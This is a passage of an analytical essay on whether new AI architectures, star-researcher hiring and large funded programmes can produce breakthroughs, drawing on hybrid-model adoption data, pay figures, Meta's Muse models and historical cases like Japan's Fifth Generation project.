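Both sides therefore agree that methods which use more computation tend to perform better, but they disagree about which method can keep using it. The distinction has become less clear since late 2024, because laboratories now train language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Those models learn partly from their own attempts, though they still start from human text. The essay gives no rule for classifying such a mixture, so it can't settle the argument.

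### Replacing attention: a test of the charge

Attention is a good test because researchers have proposed serious alternatives, and their adoption in large models is publicly documented. The alternatives are attractive because ordinary attention needs a lot of computing power on long texts.

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a table of fixed size, S. For the piece of text at position t, with key kₜ, value vₜ and query qₜ, the simplest version computes

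Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
output = Sₜqₜ

The first line adds the new information to the table, and the second retrieves whatever is relevant to the query. If each key and value is a list of 128 numbers, the table holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. But it can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, and beyond that, memories start to interfere with each other.

Later versions are better at removing old information from the table. DeltaNet first looks up what the table already returns for a key and stores only the correction, so new information can replace the old instead of being added to it. Gated DeltaNet can also fade the whole table when the earlier text no longer matters, and Kimi Delta Attention can fade different parts at different rates.

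State-space models came from the mathematics of control systems but work in a similar way. They carry a summary h of the text so far and update it with each new input x:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ
yₜ = Chₜ

A determines how much of the old summary the layer keeps, B determines what it adds, and C determines what it outputs. In S4, an influential state space model from 2021, A, B and C were the same for every word. Mamba, published in December 2023, made the update depend on the current input, so the model can keep a name and ignore a filler word.

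The table shows how long these ideas took to reach a released model with more than 50 billion parameters.

| Technique | First public description | First released model of that size | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention | June 2020 | MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | 55 months |
| Delta rule for linear attention | February 2021 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 55 months |
| S4 | October 2021 | Jamba, which uses its successor Mamba, March 2024 | 29 months |
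| Mamba | December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 | 3 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 months |

The original ideas took between two and a half and five years to be deployed, while the refined versions took less than a year. Researchers spent part of the longer delay developing better methods. Mamba, for instance, needed both the input-dependent update and a special program to run it efficiently on graphics chips.

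All three models in the table are hybrids that keep some attention layers, for a good technical reason. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying or looking up exact details from the text. A hybrid with only a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

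Hybrids have since become common. Raschka lists 93 models dated between January and 23 November 2026. Of these, 24 combine attention with linear attention or state-space layers. Another four, all from the start-up Liquid AI, combine attention with short convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring words. All 93 use at least some attention. The share with linear attention or state-space layers rose from 8 of 45 in the first half of the year to 16 of 48 since July, though five of the later models reuse another model's design unchanged. Raschka chose which models to include, and the catalogue leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

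Some of the hybrids are very large. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 layers and a compressed form of ordinary attention in the other 24. At its maximum length of about a million tokens, its growing memory store takes about 27 gigabytes, compared with about 93 for GLM-5.2, which uses sparse attention in every layer.

But attention has improved too. DeepSeek's largest V4 model uses compressed forms of attention and needs about 10 gigabytes at the same length, excluding the fixed-size parts of the store. Some developers have also moved away from the alternatives. MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its models in early 2025 but returned to full attention that October, saying that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning had become clear only at larger scale. IBM promoted Mamba layers as the main new feature of its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025,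 but its 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model uses only attention.

Several companies paid for large trials of alternatives to attention, kept them where they helped and dropped them where they didn't. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the focus on scaled transformers has starved other approaches. But Mamba and DeltaNet layers are incremental techniques, because they fit into an existing stack of layers and train on the same text in the same way. Their success is weak evidence of how laboratories would treat an idea that also required new data and training methods.

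### Diffusion language models and world models

A diffusion language model starts with a passage in which most or all of the tokens are hidden, predicts many of them at once, and improves the passage over several rounds, rather than producing one token after another. The main benefit is speed. In 2025, the start-up Inception reported that its Mercury models generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single H100, and Google demonstrated an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May of that year.

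World models predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Some generate video or a three-dimensional space that a user can explore. Others, including those favoured by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, predict an abstract summary of what will happen and ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of individual leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot data. It could control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, and moved unfamiliar objects to a target position in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

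Most of these systems still use transformers, but they are either not trained to predict the next word or not trained on text alone. A count of architectures would therefore miss much of the variety in current research, and a world-model company could succeed without weakening the transformer's position.

### How much money goes to other approaches?

Investors have given large sums to companies that promise something other than a bigger language model. The table lists the main funding rounds of six of them.

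| Company | Main approach | Funding round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion, April 2026 |
| AMI Labs, co-founded by LeCun | World models | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li | Three-dimensional world models | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Liquid AI | Small, efficient hybrid models | $250 million, December 2024 |
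| Sakana AI, co-founded by Jones | Methods inspired by nature | $135 million, November 2025 |
| Inception | Diffusion language models | $50 million, November 2025 |

Together the rounds total about $3.6 billion, or about 40 per cent of what OpenAI alone was on course to spend on research compute in 2025, and that money has to cover salaries and several years of work. The companies pursuing alternatives therefore have much less money than the leading laboratories. Still, AMI Labs could afford hundreds of the $2 million training runs in the earlier example, so lack of money no longer explains why nobody has tested its approach at a moderate scale.

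Results so far are modest. Liquid AI's models in Raschka's catalogue have at most 8.3 billion parameters. World Labs and Inception sell products, but for narrower uses than a general chatbot. At Sakana AI, Jones gave an employee a week to explore a network with timing loosely modelled on the brain's, and the resulting "continuous thought machine" earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. None of the six companies appears to have a general-purpose system that rivals the leading language models. However, the three largest funding rounds are less than a year old, and given how long earlier new kinds of system took to develop, it would be surprising if the money had produced one already.

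### The wager on 2027

Rush has a public bet on this question with Jonathan Frankle, an AI researcher who was at Harvard at the time. The proposition, as listed in Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it.

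Rush took his side because S4 had impressed him and he wanted to believe that a lab with a small budget could still invent something radically new. But by October 2022 he expected to lose. He told Potts that developers of very large models have to plan years ahead and so avoid major design changes. He also described a loop in which chipmakers adapt their hardware to the transformer because it works, which makes other designs harder to explore.

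The bet was still open in late November 2026, and Frankle looks likely to win. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98 per cent for transformers in November 2025, though it had only 19 forecasters. The Manifold market stood at 64 per cent in April 2026. Uncertainty about whether hybrids count as transformers may explain part of the difference. One trader on Manifold reported that Rush would count a mixture-of-experts model as a transformer if its experts were transformers, but the market page has no ruling from him on hybrids like Jamba.

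Every model in Raschka's 2026 catalogue plausibly qualifies as "Transformer-like" if hybrids count. If they don't, the result depends on which models lead the benchmarks and on their designs, which outsiders can't check for closed models.

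## Can hiring star researchers buy breakthroughs?

Hiring star researchers can help an AI company catch up with its rivals, but there is little evidence that it produces breakthroughs. In the clearest case, Meta recruited researchers at enormous cost after a disappointing model in April 2025, and by October 2026 it had a model about as good as those of the leading laboratories. Meta attributes the improvement mostly to greater scale.

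### What AI researchers earn

The most famous pay figures have the weakest evidence behind them.

| Figure | Where it comes from | How reliable it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £2.3 million in pay and shares per employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary, 2025 | Accounts filed in Britain | Documented, but an average over all jobs |
| About $203,000 in pay per employee at MiniMax, 2025 | The company's financial data | Documented, also an average |
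| $1.5 million in shares per employee at OpenAI worldwide, 2025 | Projections shown to investors | Probably close, but not audited |
| Over $200 million across several years for Ruoming Pang, who moved from Apple to Meta | Press reports | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Signing bonuses of $100 million from Meta | A rival's chief executive | Disputed |
| 8 to 9 million yuan a year for the best new PhDs in China | A headhunter | Rumour |

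The best evidence on pay is the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. According to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*, the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people and spent £87 million on their wages and £168 million on their shares. Total pay per employee more than doubled in a year. Researchers probably earn more than the average, since the London office also employs sales and policy staff. But about two-thirds of the total is the estimated value of shares, which employees may not be able to sell straight away.

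The worldwide figure covers about 4,000 people, Fortune (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, which implies share awards of about $6 billion in 2025. That was 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 other technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The awards also equalled about two-thirds of what OpenAI was on course to spend on research compute that year, so pay is a serious cost even for a company that buys so many chips.

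In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million bonuses. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers. Meta's spokesman, according to the same article, denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of payment. Both could be right if Meta offered packages worth $100 million over several years and people called them bonuses.

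Companies also buy start-ups, or parts of them, to get their staff. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, from his start-up Character.AI. The money also paid for a licence to the start-up's technology and bought out its investors. According to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2025 that such deals might be unfair competition, and the Justice Department then investigated Google's deal.

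Chinese pay figures come mostly from recruiters, who earn more when salaries rise. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a handful of people at each company can earn 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), 10 to 20 at each large company earn more than 10 million, and ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million. A year earlier, ordinary researchers had expected a little over 1 million. MiniMax's average pay is much lower, which suggests that such salaries are far from universal. But 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports that Seed, ByteDance's model team, tries to beat offers from OpenAI and Anthropic by 50 per cent.

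### How much of the money buys extra research?

When research budgets rise faster than the supply of researchers, part of the money only raises pay. Using American survey data on earnings, Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that scientists and engineers earned significantly more when the federal government spent more on research, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates ignoring this effect may overstate the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50 per cent.

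The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in researchers that follows a 1 per cent rise in pay. If a company multiplies its pay budget by b, the number of researchers grows by a factor of

b^(ε/(1 + ε))

If the budget doubles and ε is 0.25, the company gets 15 per cent more researchers and pays each 74 per cent more. If ε is 2, it gets 59 per cent more researchers and pays each 26 per cent more.

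Higher pay does least to increase the supply of people who have already trained a frontier model. 이's Korean news report on Meta's recruiting, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, cites one recruiter's estimate that there are 1,000 to 2,000 of them worldwide. A Chinese headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run. Both figures are guesses by recruiters, who profit when talent is scarce, but no budget could double either number in a few months.

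The supply of AI researchers as a whole is much larger. The NeurIPS conference accepted papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, and most of them have presumably never worked on a frontier model. Frontier laboratories' rapid staff growth also suggests that ε is fairly high for a single company. It is lower for the field as a whole, because companies hire partly from each other and from universities. 钟 reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 professors who had left American universities for four AI companies over several years.

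Goolsbee's percentages probably overstate the problem for AI, because he studied research in which salaries were most of the cost. If pay makes up a third of the cost of developing a model, and every researcher's pay doubles with no increase in output, the total cost rises by a third. The same budget then buys 25% less research, compared with 50% less if pay were the whole cost.

### What a new employer gets

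Chinese researchers call the many choices behind a training run its recipe. These include the size of the model, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. People who worked on the model remember many details that never appear in a paper, such as which data the team threw away. Even a company that wants to write all of this down finds it hard to do.

Knowledge of failed experiments can be the most useful thing a new hire brings. In the Tencent trials of altered transformers, 13 of the 19 changes brought no clear gain. A researcher who remembered which ones could keep a new employer from repeating them. That would save only a few thousand dollars at the smaller size Tencent used. But a full-scale experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, according to 华尔街见闻, so knowing which experiments to skip can be worth far more than most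 salaries.

A researcher who is good at choosing which experiments to run can also justify very high pay without making a breakthrough. Someone who made OpenAI's $9 billion of research compute 1 per cent more productive would be worth $90 million a year. A company may pay even more to keep that person away from a rival. 宁明亮Seerning thinks that this defensive motive largely determines pay, in which case pay partly reflects how close the competition is.

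Star researchers bring colleagues with them. After Pang left Apple for Meta, three members of his team followed. He had led a group of only 50 to 60 people, and about a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation that year, according to 이. Three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office also moved to Meta together. People who have worked together for years can probably start on a new model sooner than strangers.

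Star researchers still need computing power. Less than two years after the $2.7 billion deal, Shazeer told one of his teams at Google that the company had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards (Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*). A researcher who tests ideas at scale may prefer a job with a large allocation of chips to one with a larger salary.

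The closest historical parallel is biotechnology. In *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby (1996) identified 327 star scientists from a database of published genetic sequences. Where and when these stars published strongly predicted where and when firms began to use biotechnology. Stars who worked at the bench with a firm's own scientists mattered most. For an average firm, five papers co-written with an academic star were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees.

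Promising firms may have attracted the stars, so these numbers don't prove that the stars caused the success. AI techniques are hard to learn from papers, as the new genetic techniques were, so hiring stars could help AI firms in a similar way. But Zucker and Darby estimated that the genetic stars' knowledge kept its extraordinary value for 10 to 15 years, whereas AI recipes go out of date quickly. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, says that "an expert from a year ago isn't necessarily one today" (TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*).

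### Moving know-how is not the same as finding ideas

The firms Zucker and Darby studied gained from knowledge that the stars already had. Much of the AI hiring market works the same way. 华尔街见闻 cites industry insiders who say that a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on training Kimi K3 for programming, which had been one of Zhipu's strengths. If so, Moonshot improved and Zhipu lost part of its advantage, but the hire itself added no new knowledge to the field.

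Staff moves between laboratories can still help the field indirectly. If each laboratory spends a tenth of its experimental compute rediscovering what its rivals know, and staff moves cut this to a twentieth, each has about 6 per cent more compute for new questions. This benefit grows as companies publish less, because departing staff become one of the few ways know-how spreads. Know-how can also spread without anyone changing jobs, since some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews.

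Constant moves between companies are also expensive for employers. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed's foundation-model team in a year, according to 凤凰网's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). One employee told 华尔街见闻 that Seed deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas, so that one can continue if a rival hires the other. The second team may do useful work, but Seed is paying for it partly to protect itself against poaching.

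Short tenures at a company can result from rapid hiring as well as instability. According to one tracker, the median researcher at Anthropic has been there 0.8 years, and the company's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, apparently within a year. If so, at least 60 per cent of the current researchers joined during that year, and the median would be under a year even if nobody had left.

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, 2010) examines how much stars contribute to other people's ideas by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It compares the output of the stars' co-authors before and after the death with that of similar scientists. The co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for journal quality, and the loss was lasting. It was larger for those who worked on similar topics, while physical distance from the star made less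 difference, so the stars seem to have contributed ideas and not just daily help.

An AI star probably has more influence on close colleagues, because a whole team works on one model and a single bad decision can waste months of computing. However, a poached researcher keeps working in the field, so the new employer gains what the old one loses, and the total effect on new ideas could be close to zero.

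*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the research areas of 452 star life scientists who died early. After a star's death, collaborators published less in the area, but outsiders who had never worked with the star published over 8 per cent more, and the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the star dominated the area.

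Gathering the best-known AI researchers in a few companies could discourage outsiders in a similar way, especially if investors and students follow those researchers. But most AI results are easy to check, so a star's disapproval is probably a weaker barrier than it is in the life sciences.

### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. Many users found them worse than Meta's test results suggested, and Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking. Meta previewed the largest model, Behemoth, at the same time but did not release it. The company wasn't short of hardware. Mark Zuckerberg had said it was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100 chips.

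Meta then recruited from other AI companies. On 12 June 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff and became its chief AI officer. By the end of the month, Meta had hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI and opened Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang. Zuckerberg said in July that this kind of work needs the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads.

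Meta also lost researchers, including Yann LeCun, who left to start AMI Labs. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relying on other outlets, reports that he left after tensions with Wang. The tracker that 宁明亮Seerning cites counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in one year and 785 leaving. If that is right, the hiring drive changed which research scientists worked at Meta without increasing their number.

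Meta released the first result, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. Version 1.1 followed in July, and the larger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full came out on 12 October. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reported the scores below at the launch. They are all from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

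| Model | Developer | Score, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

These scores put Meta only level with the leaders. Muse Wonder Full beat Claude Opus 5.5 by about four points on the Personal Superintelligence Index, but Meta devised that index. The model scored below both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a test of medical questions.

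Meta's small models are competitive too. Muse Ember, released on 9 November, scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eight points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026)). It did so at about a third of Haiku's cost, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). This efficiency lead may be real, but Meta's cost figures were estimates and such leads rarely last long.

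There is no sign yet of a new idea behind Meta's recovery. Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it rebuilt its training system from scratch over 14 months, and it attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model. It also introduces "Active Memory" and "Active Focus", but these are names for what the model can do, and Meta does not explain how it trained them. Meta could be keeping an important method secret, but other laboratories reached similar scores without it.

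The new staff's contribution to the recovery is harder to determine, because Meta also trained Muse Wonder in a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta's capital spending for 2026 is about $140 billion. Paying 50 star researchers $20 million each that year would cost $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of that sum. The hires would be good value if they made the chips even slightly more productive.

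Llama 4 failed even though Meta already had plenty of chips in 2025, which is the best argument that people made the difference. But the failure could also have come from bad luck or bad management, and the old team might have done better with a second attempt and the new data centre. Most likely, the hires brought recipes and judgement that let Meta catch up sooner than it would have without them.

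### Star-led start-ups and DeepSeek's graduates

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of investors betting on a star researcher. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that SSI has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. In August 2026 it had no product and just over 50 staff, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so it has raised roughly $160 million per employee.

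Sutskever thinks researchers still don't understand what makes intelligence possible, and SSI is looking for a different route to more advanced AI (Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*). SSI has not disclosed its design, so outsiders can't judge its progress. Two years is also a short time to find an insight that changes how AI is built.

Thinking Machines Lab has released more but also lost more people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, but four of its co-founders had left within a year, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing her departure. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко,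 2026) reports that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta.

Thinking Machines attributes the improvement in its second-generation Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model, to more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run (The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*). The model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below Meta's Muse Ember if both companies used the same version of the index. Both laboratories had hired well-known researchers, but Meta had far more chips, so the difference is consistent with the view that star researchers need computing power to be worth their pay.

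DeepSeek relied mainly on early-career researchers rather than stars. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the DeepSeek-V2 team had returned from abroad. Most were recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships, or people a few years into their careers. He said that latent attention grew out of one young researcher's personal interest, and that a team then spent several months making it work. Staff with an idea could use the company's chips without asking for approval.

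This group produced four of the twelve techniques in the adoption table near the start, more than any other developer. However, the table favours companies that publish their methods, and people chose DeepSeek as an example after it had succeeded. Many other teams of clever graduates have presumably invented nothing of note. DeepSeek also wasn't poor, since Liang's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021. Even so, it is a clear counterexample to the claim that a laboratory must hire famous researchers to get new ideas.

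Companies usually pay high prices for star researchers after their breakthroughs, betting that they will make more. Shazeer had already described sparse expert layers, the transformer and multi-query attention when Google paid to bring him back, and John Jumper had already led the work on AlphaFold when he left Google for Anthropic in June 2026.

DeepSeek's researchers have since become stars themselves. The headhunter interviewed by 凤凰网 says that very few core members have left to start companies, and that rivals now have to offer about 20 million yuan a year to hire one.

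## Can a funded programme hurry a fundamental insight?

Large programmes have repeatedly shortened the path from a known principle to a working system. They have done much worse when the principle was still unknown, although money has sometimes helped people find one by paying for better instruments and for time to pursue an unpromising idea. In the 1980s, the Japanese and US governments each funded a large AI programme. Both programmes produced fast computers, but neither produced the machine intelligence its planners had promised.

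### Why an insight is hard to order

In 1978 John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, joked that success would take "1.7 Einsteins", two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects, as Guillén Torres recounts in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. Money is no longer the obstacle, since 0.3 Manhattan Projects is about $11 billion adjusted for inflation, a little more than OpenAI was on course to spend on research compute in 2025.

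Funding an insight is harder than funding an engineering project because the funder can't specify in advance what the money should produce. Apollo's managers could work out from the physics of rockets which tasks a Moon landing required, speed up those tasks and cut everything else. Cutting this way does damage in a field where nobody can predict which research will matter. For example, an AI programme that cut every unfashionable topic in 1983 would have cut neural networks.

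The useful result may also come from an unrelated line of work. In 1966, the biologist Thomas Brock collected bacteria from hot springs in Yellowstone to learn how anything could live there. An enzyme from those bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA automatically, which no planner of genetic research would have foreseen. Other results depend on earlier discoveries. A drug company in 1971 could not have designed a drug against the protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, because biologists had not yet identified it.

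People who think money helps can accept all of this and still reply that it buys more attempts, better instruments and patience. In 1945, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, set up a group to find a solid-state replacement for the vacuum tube. Its first design failed. John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the electric field the design relied on, and in December 1947 he and Walter Brattain had a working transistor. The group had a clear goal but was also free to find out why its first design didn't work. It also benefited from unusually pure germanium that other researchers had developed for wartime radar.

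Impatient funders can delay an insight. Katalin Karikó spent much of the 1990s failing to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions inside cells. In 2005, she and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the molecule's building blocks avoids a harmful immune reaction, a discovery that later made messenger RNA vaccines practical. With a more patient funder, they might have made it several years earlier.

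### What researchers knew when the programmes began

| Programme | Cost at the time | State of knowledge at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | About $2 billion | Nuclear fission, reported in early 1939 | First atomic bomb test, July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | About $25 billion | The physics of rockets and orbits | Moon landing, July 1969 |
| US war on cancer, from 1971 | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Drugs for a few cancers, but little idea what makes a cell cancerous | Death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
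| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | About $417 million | Logic programming on small problems | Parallel computers, no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Expert systems in narrow fields | Better computers and speech recognition, no machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021 | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | How to make stable messenger RNA, and which viral protein to target | First vaccines authorised, December 2020 |

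Even the successful programmes had to solve hard problems, and they used much of their money to try several solutions at once. The Manhattan Project pursued three ways of enriching uranium while it built reactors to make plutonium. In 1944, its scientists discovered that their plutonium would go off too early in the simple bomb they had planned. A small group was already working on a design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. The laboratory reorganised around that design and tested it successfully a year later. Warp Speed likewise backed three kinds of vaccine, although the first that regulators authorised, Pfizer's, had only an advance order from the programme and no development money.

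The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much a funded programme depends on what researchers know at the start. In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. But HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and researchers did not know how to produce lasting protection against it. Four decades of well-funded work had not produced an approved vaccine by 2025.

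The war on cancer began with similar optimism. Its supporters compared it to the Moon landing, but the biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that it was like aiming for the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. Much of the early money went into a search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but work on animal viruses helped to reveal that normal cells contain genes that can turn cancerous. The leukaemia drug imatinib, one of the first to use this kind of knowledge, reached American patients in 2001, thirty years after the programme began. Some of the fall in cancer deaths came from people giving up smoking.

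So the cancer funding probably did hurry an insight, though not one its planners had asked for. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened if the United States had spent less.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave the work to a new research centre, ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Many were on loan from computer companies for about three years.

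The plan was to build parallel computers that would run logic programs. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. Planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*.

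The engineers reached the lower end of that target, at about 150 million. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and programs that ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Researchers used the machines for legal reasoning, genetic data and automatic theorem proving, mostly as demonstrations.

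To combine logic programming with parallel computers, ICOT gave up one of logic programming's attractions, the automatic search for alternatives. Prolog, the best-known logic language, can go back and try another rule when one leads nowhere. ICOT's parallel language instead used what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls "committed choice", in which the computer tests a condition attached to each rule, takes the first rule whose condition holds, and abandons the rest. This makes it easier to run many parts of a program at once, but the programmer has to write any search for alternatives separately.

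The project failed in the market. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) reports that Japanese companies refused to turn the hardware into products, partly because ordinary single processors were getting faster quickly. It also blames logic programming for being verbose and much less efficient than message passing, the rival approach it favours. ICOT seems to have accepted the point about hardware. In a two-year follow-on project, its researchers moved their programming system to ordinary Unix computers (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*).

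A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the failure to produce intelligent machines. A modern desktop computer can probably run Prolog about as fast as ICOT's parallel machines, yet after decades of such hardware, logic programs still lack common sense. Computers lacked a way to acquire and use the vast amount of everyday knowledge that people never write down as rules. In 1983, nobody at ICOT was working on common-sense reasoning.

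Some people closer to the project judged it more kindly. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called it "such an outstanding success", but he had worked with its members. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* makes the more modest claim that the project accelerated research elsewhere and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. That would fit the aims of its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who told *Creative Computing* (1984) that a national project wasn't the way to get short-term benefits, though he did expect its technology to end up in personal computers.

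The case is also weaker evidence about abundant money than its fame suggests. After inflation, the whole project cost about as much as seven weeks of OpenAI's planned research compute in 2025. It shows that a modest budget spent on the wrong foundation will not produce AI, but it doesn't show what a hundred times as much money spread over many foundations would have done.

### The American reply

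DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, partly in response to Japan, and planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years. The programme aimed to produce three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-planning system for the navy. Planners worked backwards from these to the vision, speech and reasoning software the systems would need, and then to the computers and chips needed to run it.

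DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at 3 km/h, and two years later it reached about 20 km/h. But its software found the road largely by colour and brightness, so shadows and changing light could confuse it, and DARPA dropped the vehicle before the end of the decade.

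Computing power really was short in this case. In 2005, a Stanford team won DARPA's 212-kilometre desert race for driverless cars with six ordinary processors, which together ran at about 10 billion cycles a second. That is close to the bottom of the 1983 estimate, although the estimate was in instructions, which aren't the same as cycles. No budget could have put that much computing power in a truck in 1985. The Stanford car also had better laser sensors and software that learned what drivable ground looked like, so the older vehicle lacked more than faster chips.

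Some of the initiative's best results came from methods outside the main plan, which relied heavily on hand-written rules. In 1988, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system used statistical models trained on speech recordings to recognise a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It got about 96 per cent of words right for speakers who were not in those recordings, when a strict grammar limited which words could come next. A year later, Dean Pomerleau, also at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van from camera images. He trained it on Warp, a parallel computer that DARPA had paid for with other uses in mind.

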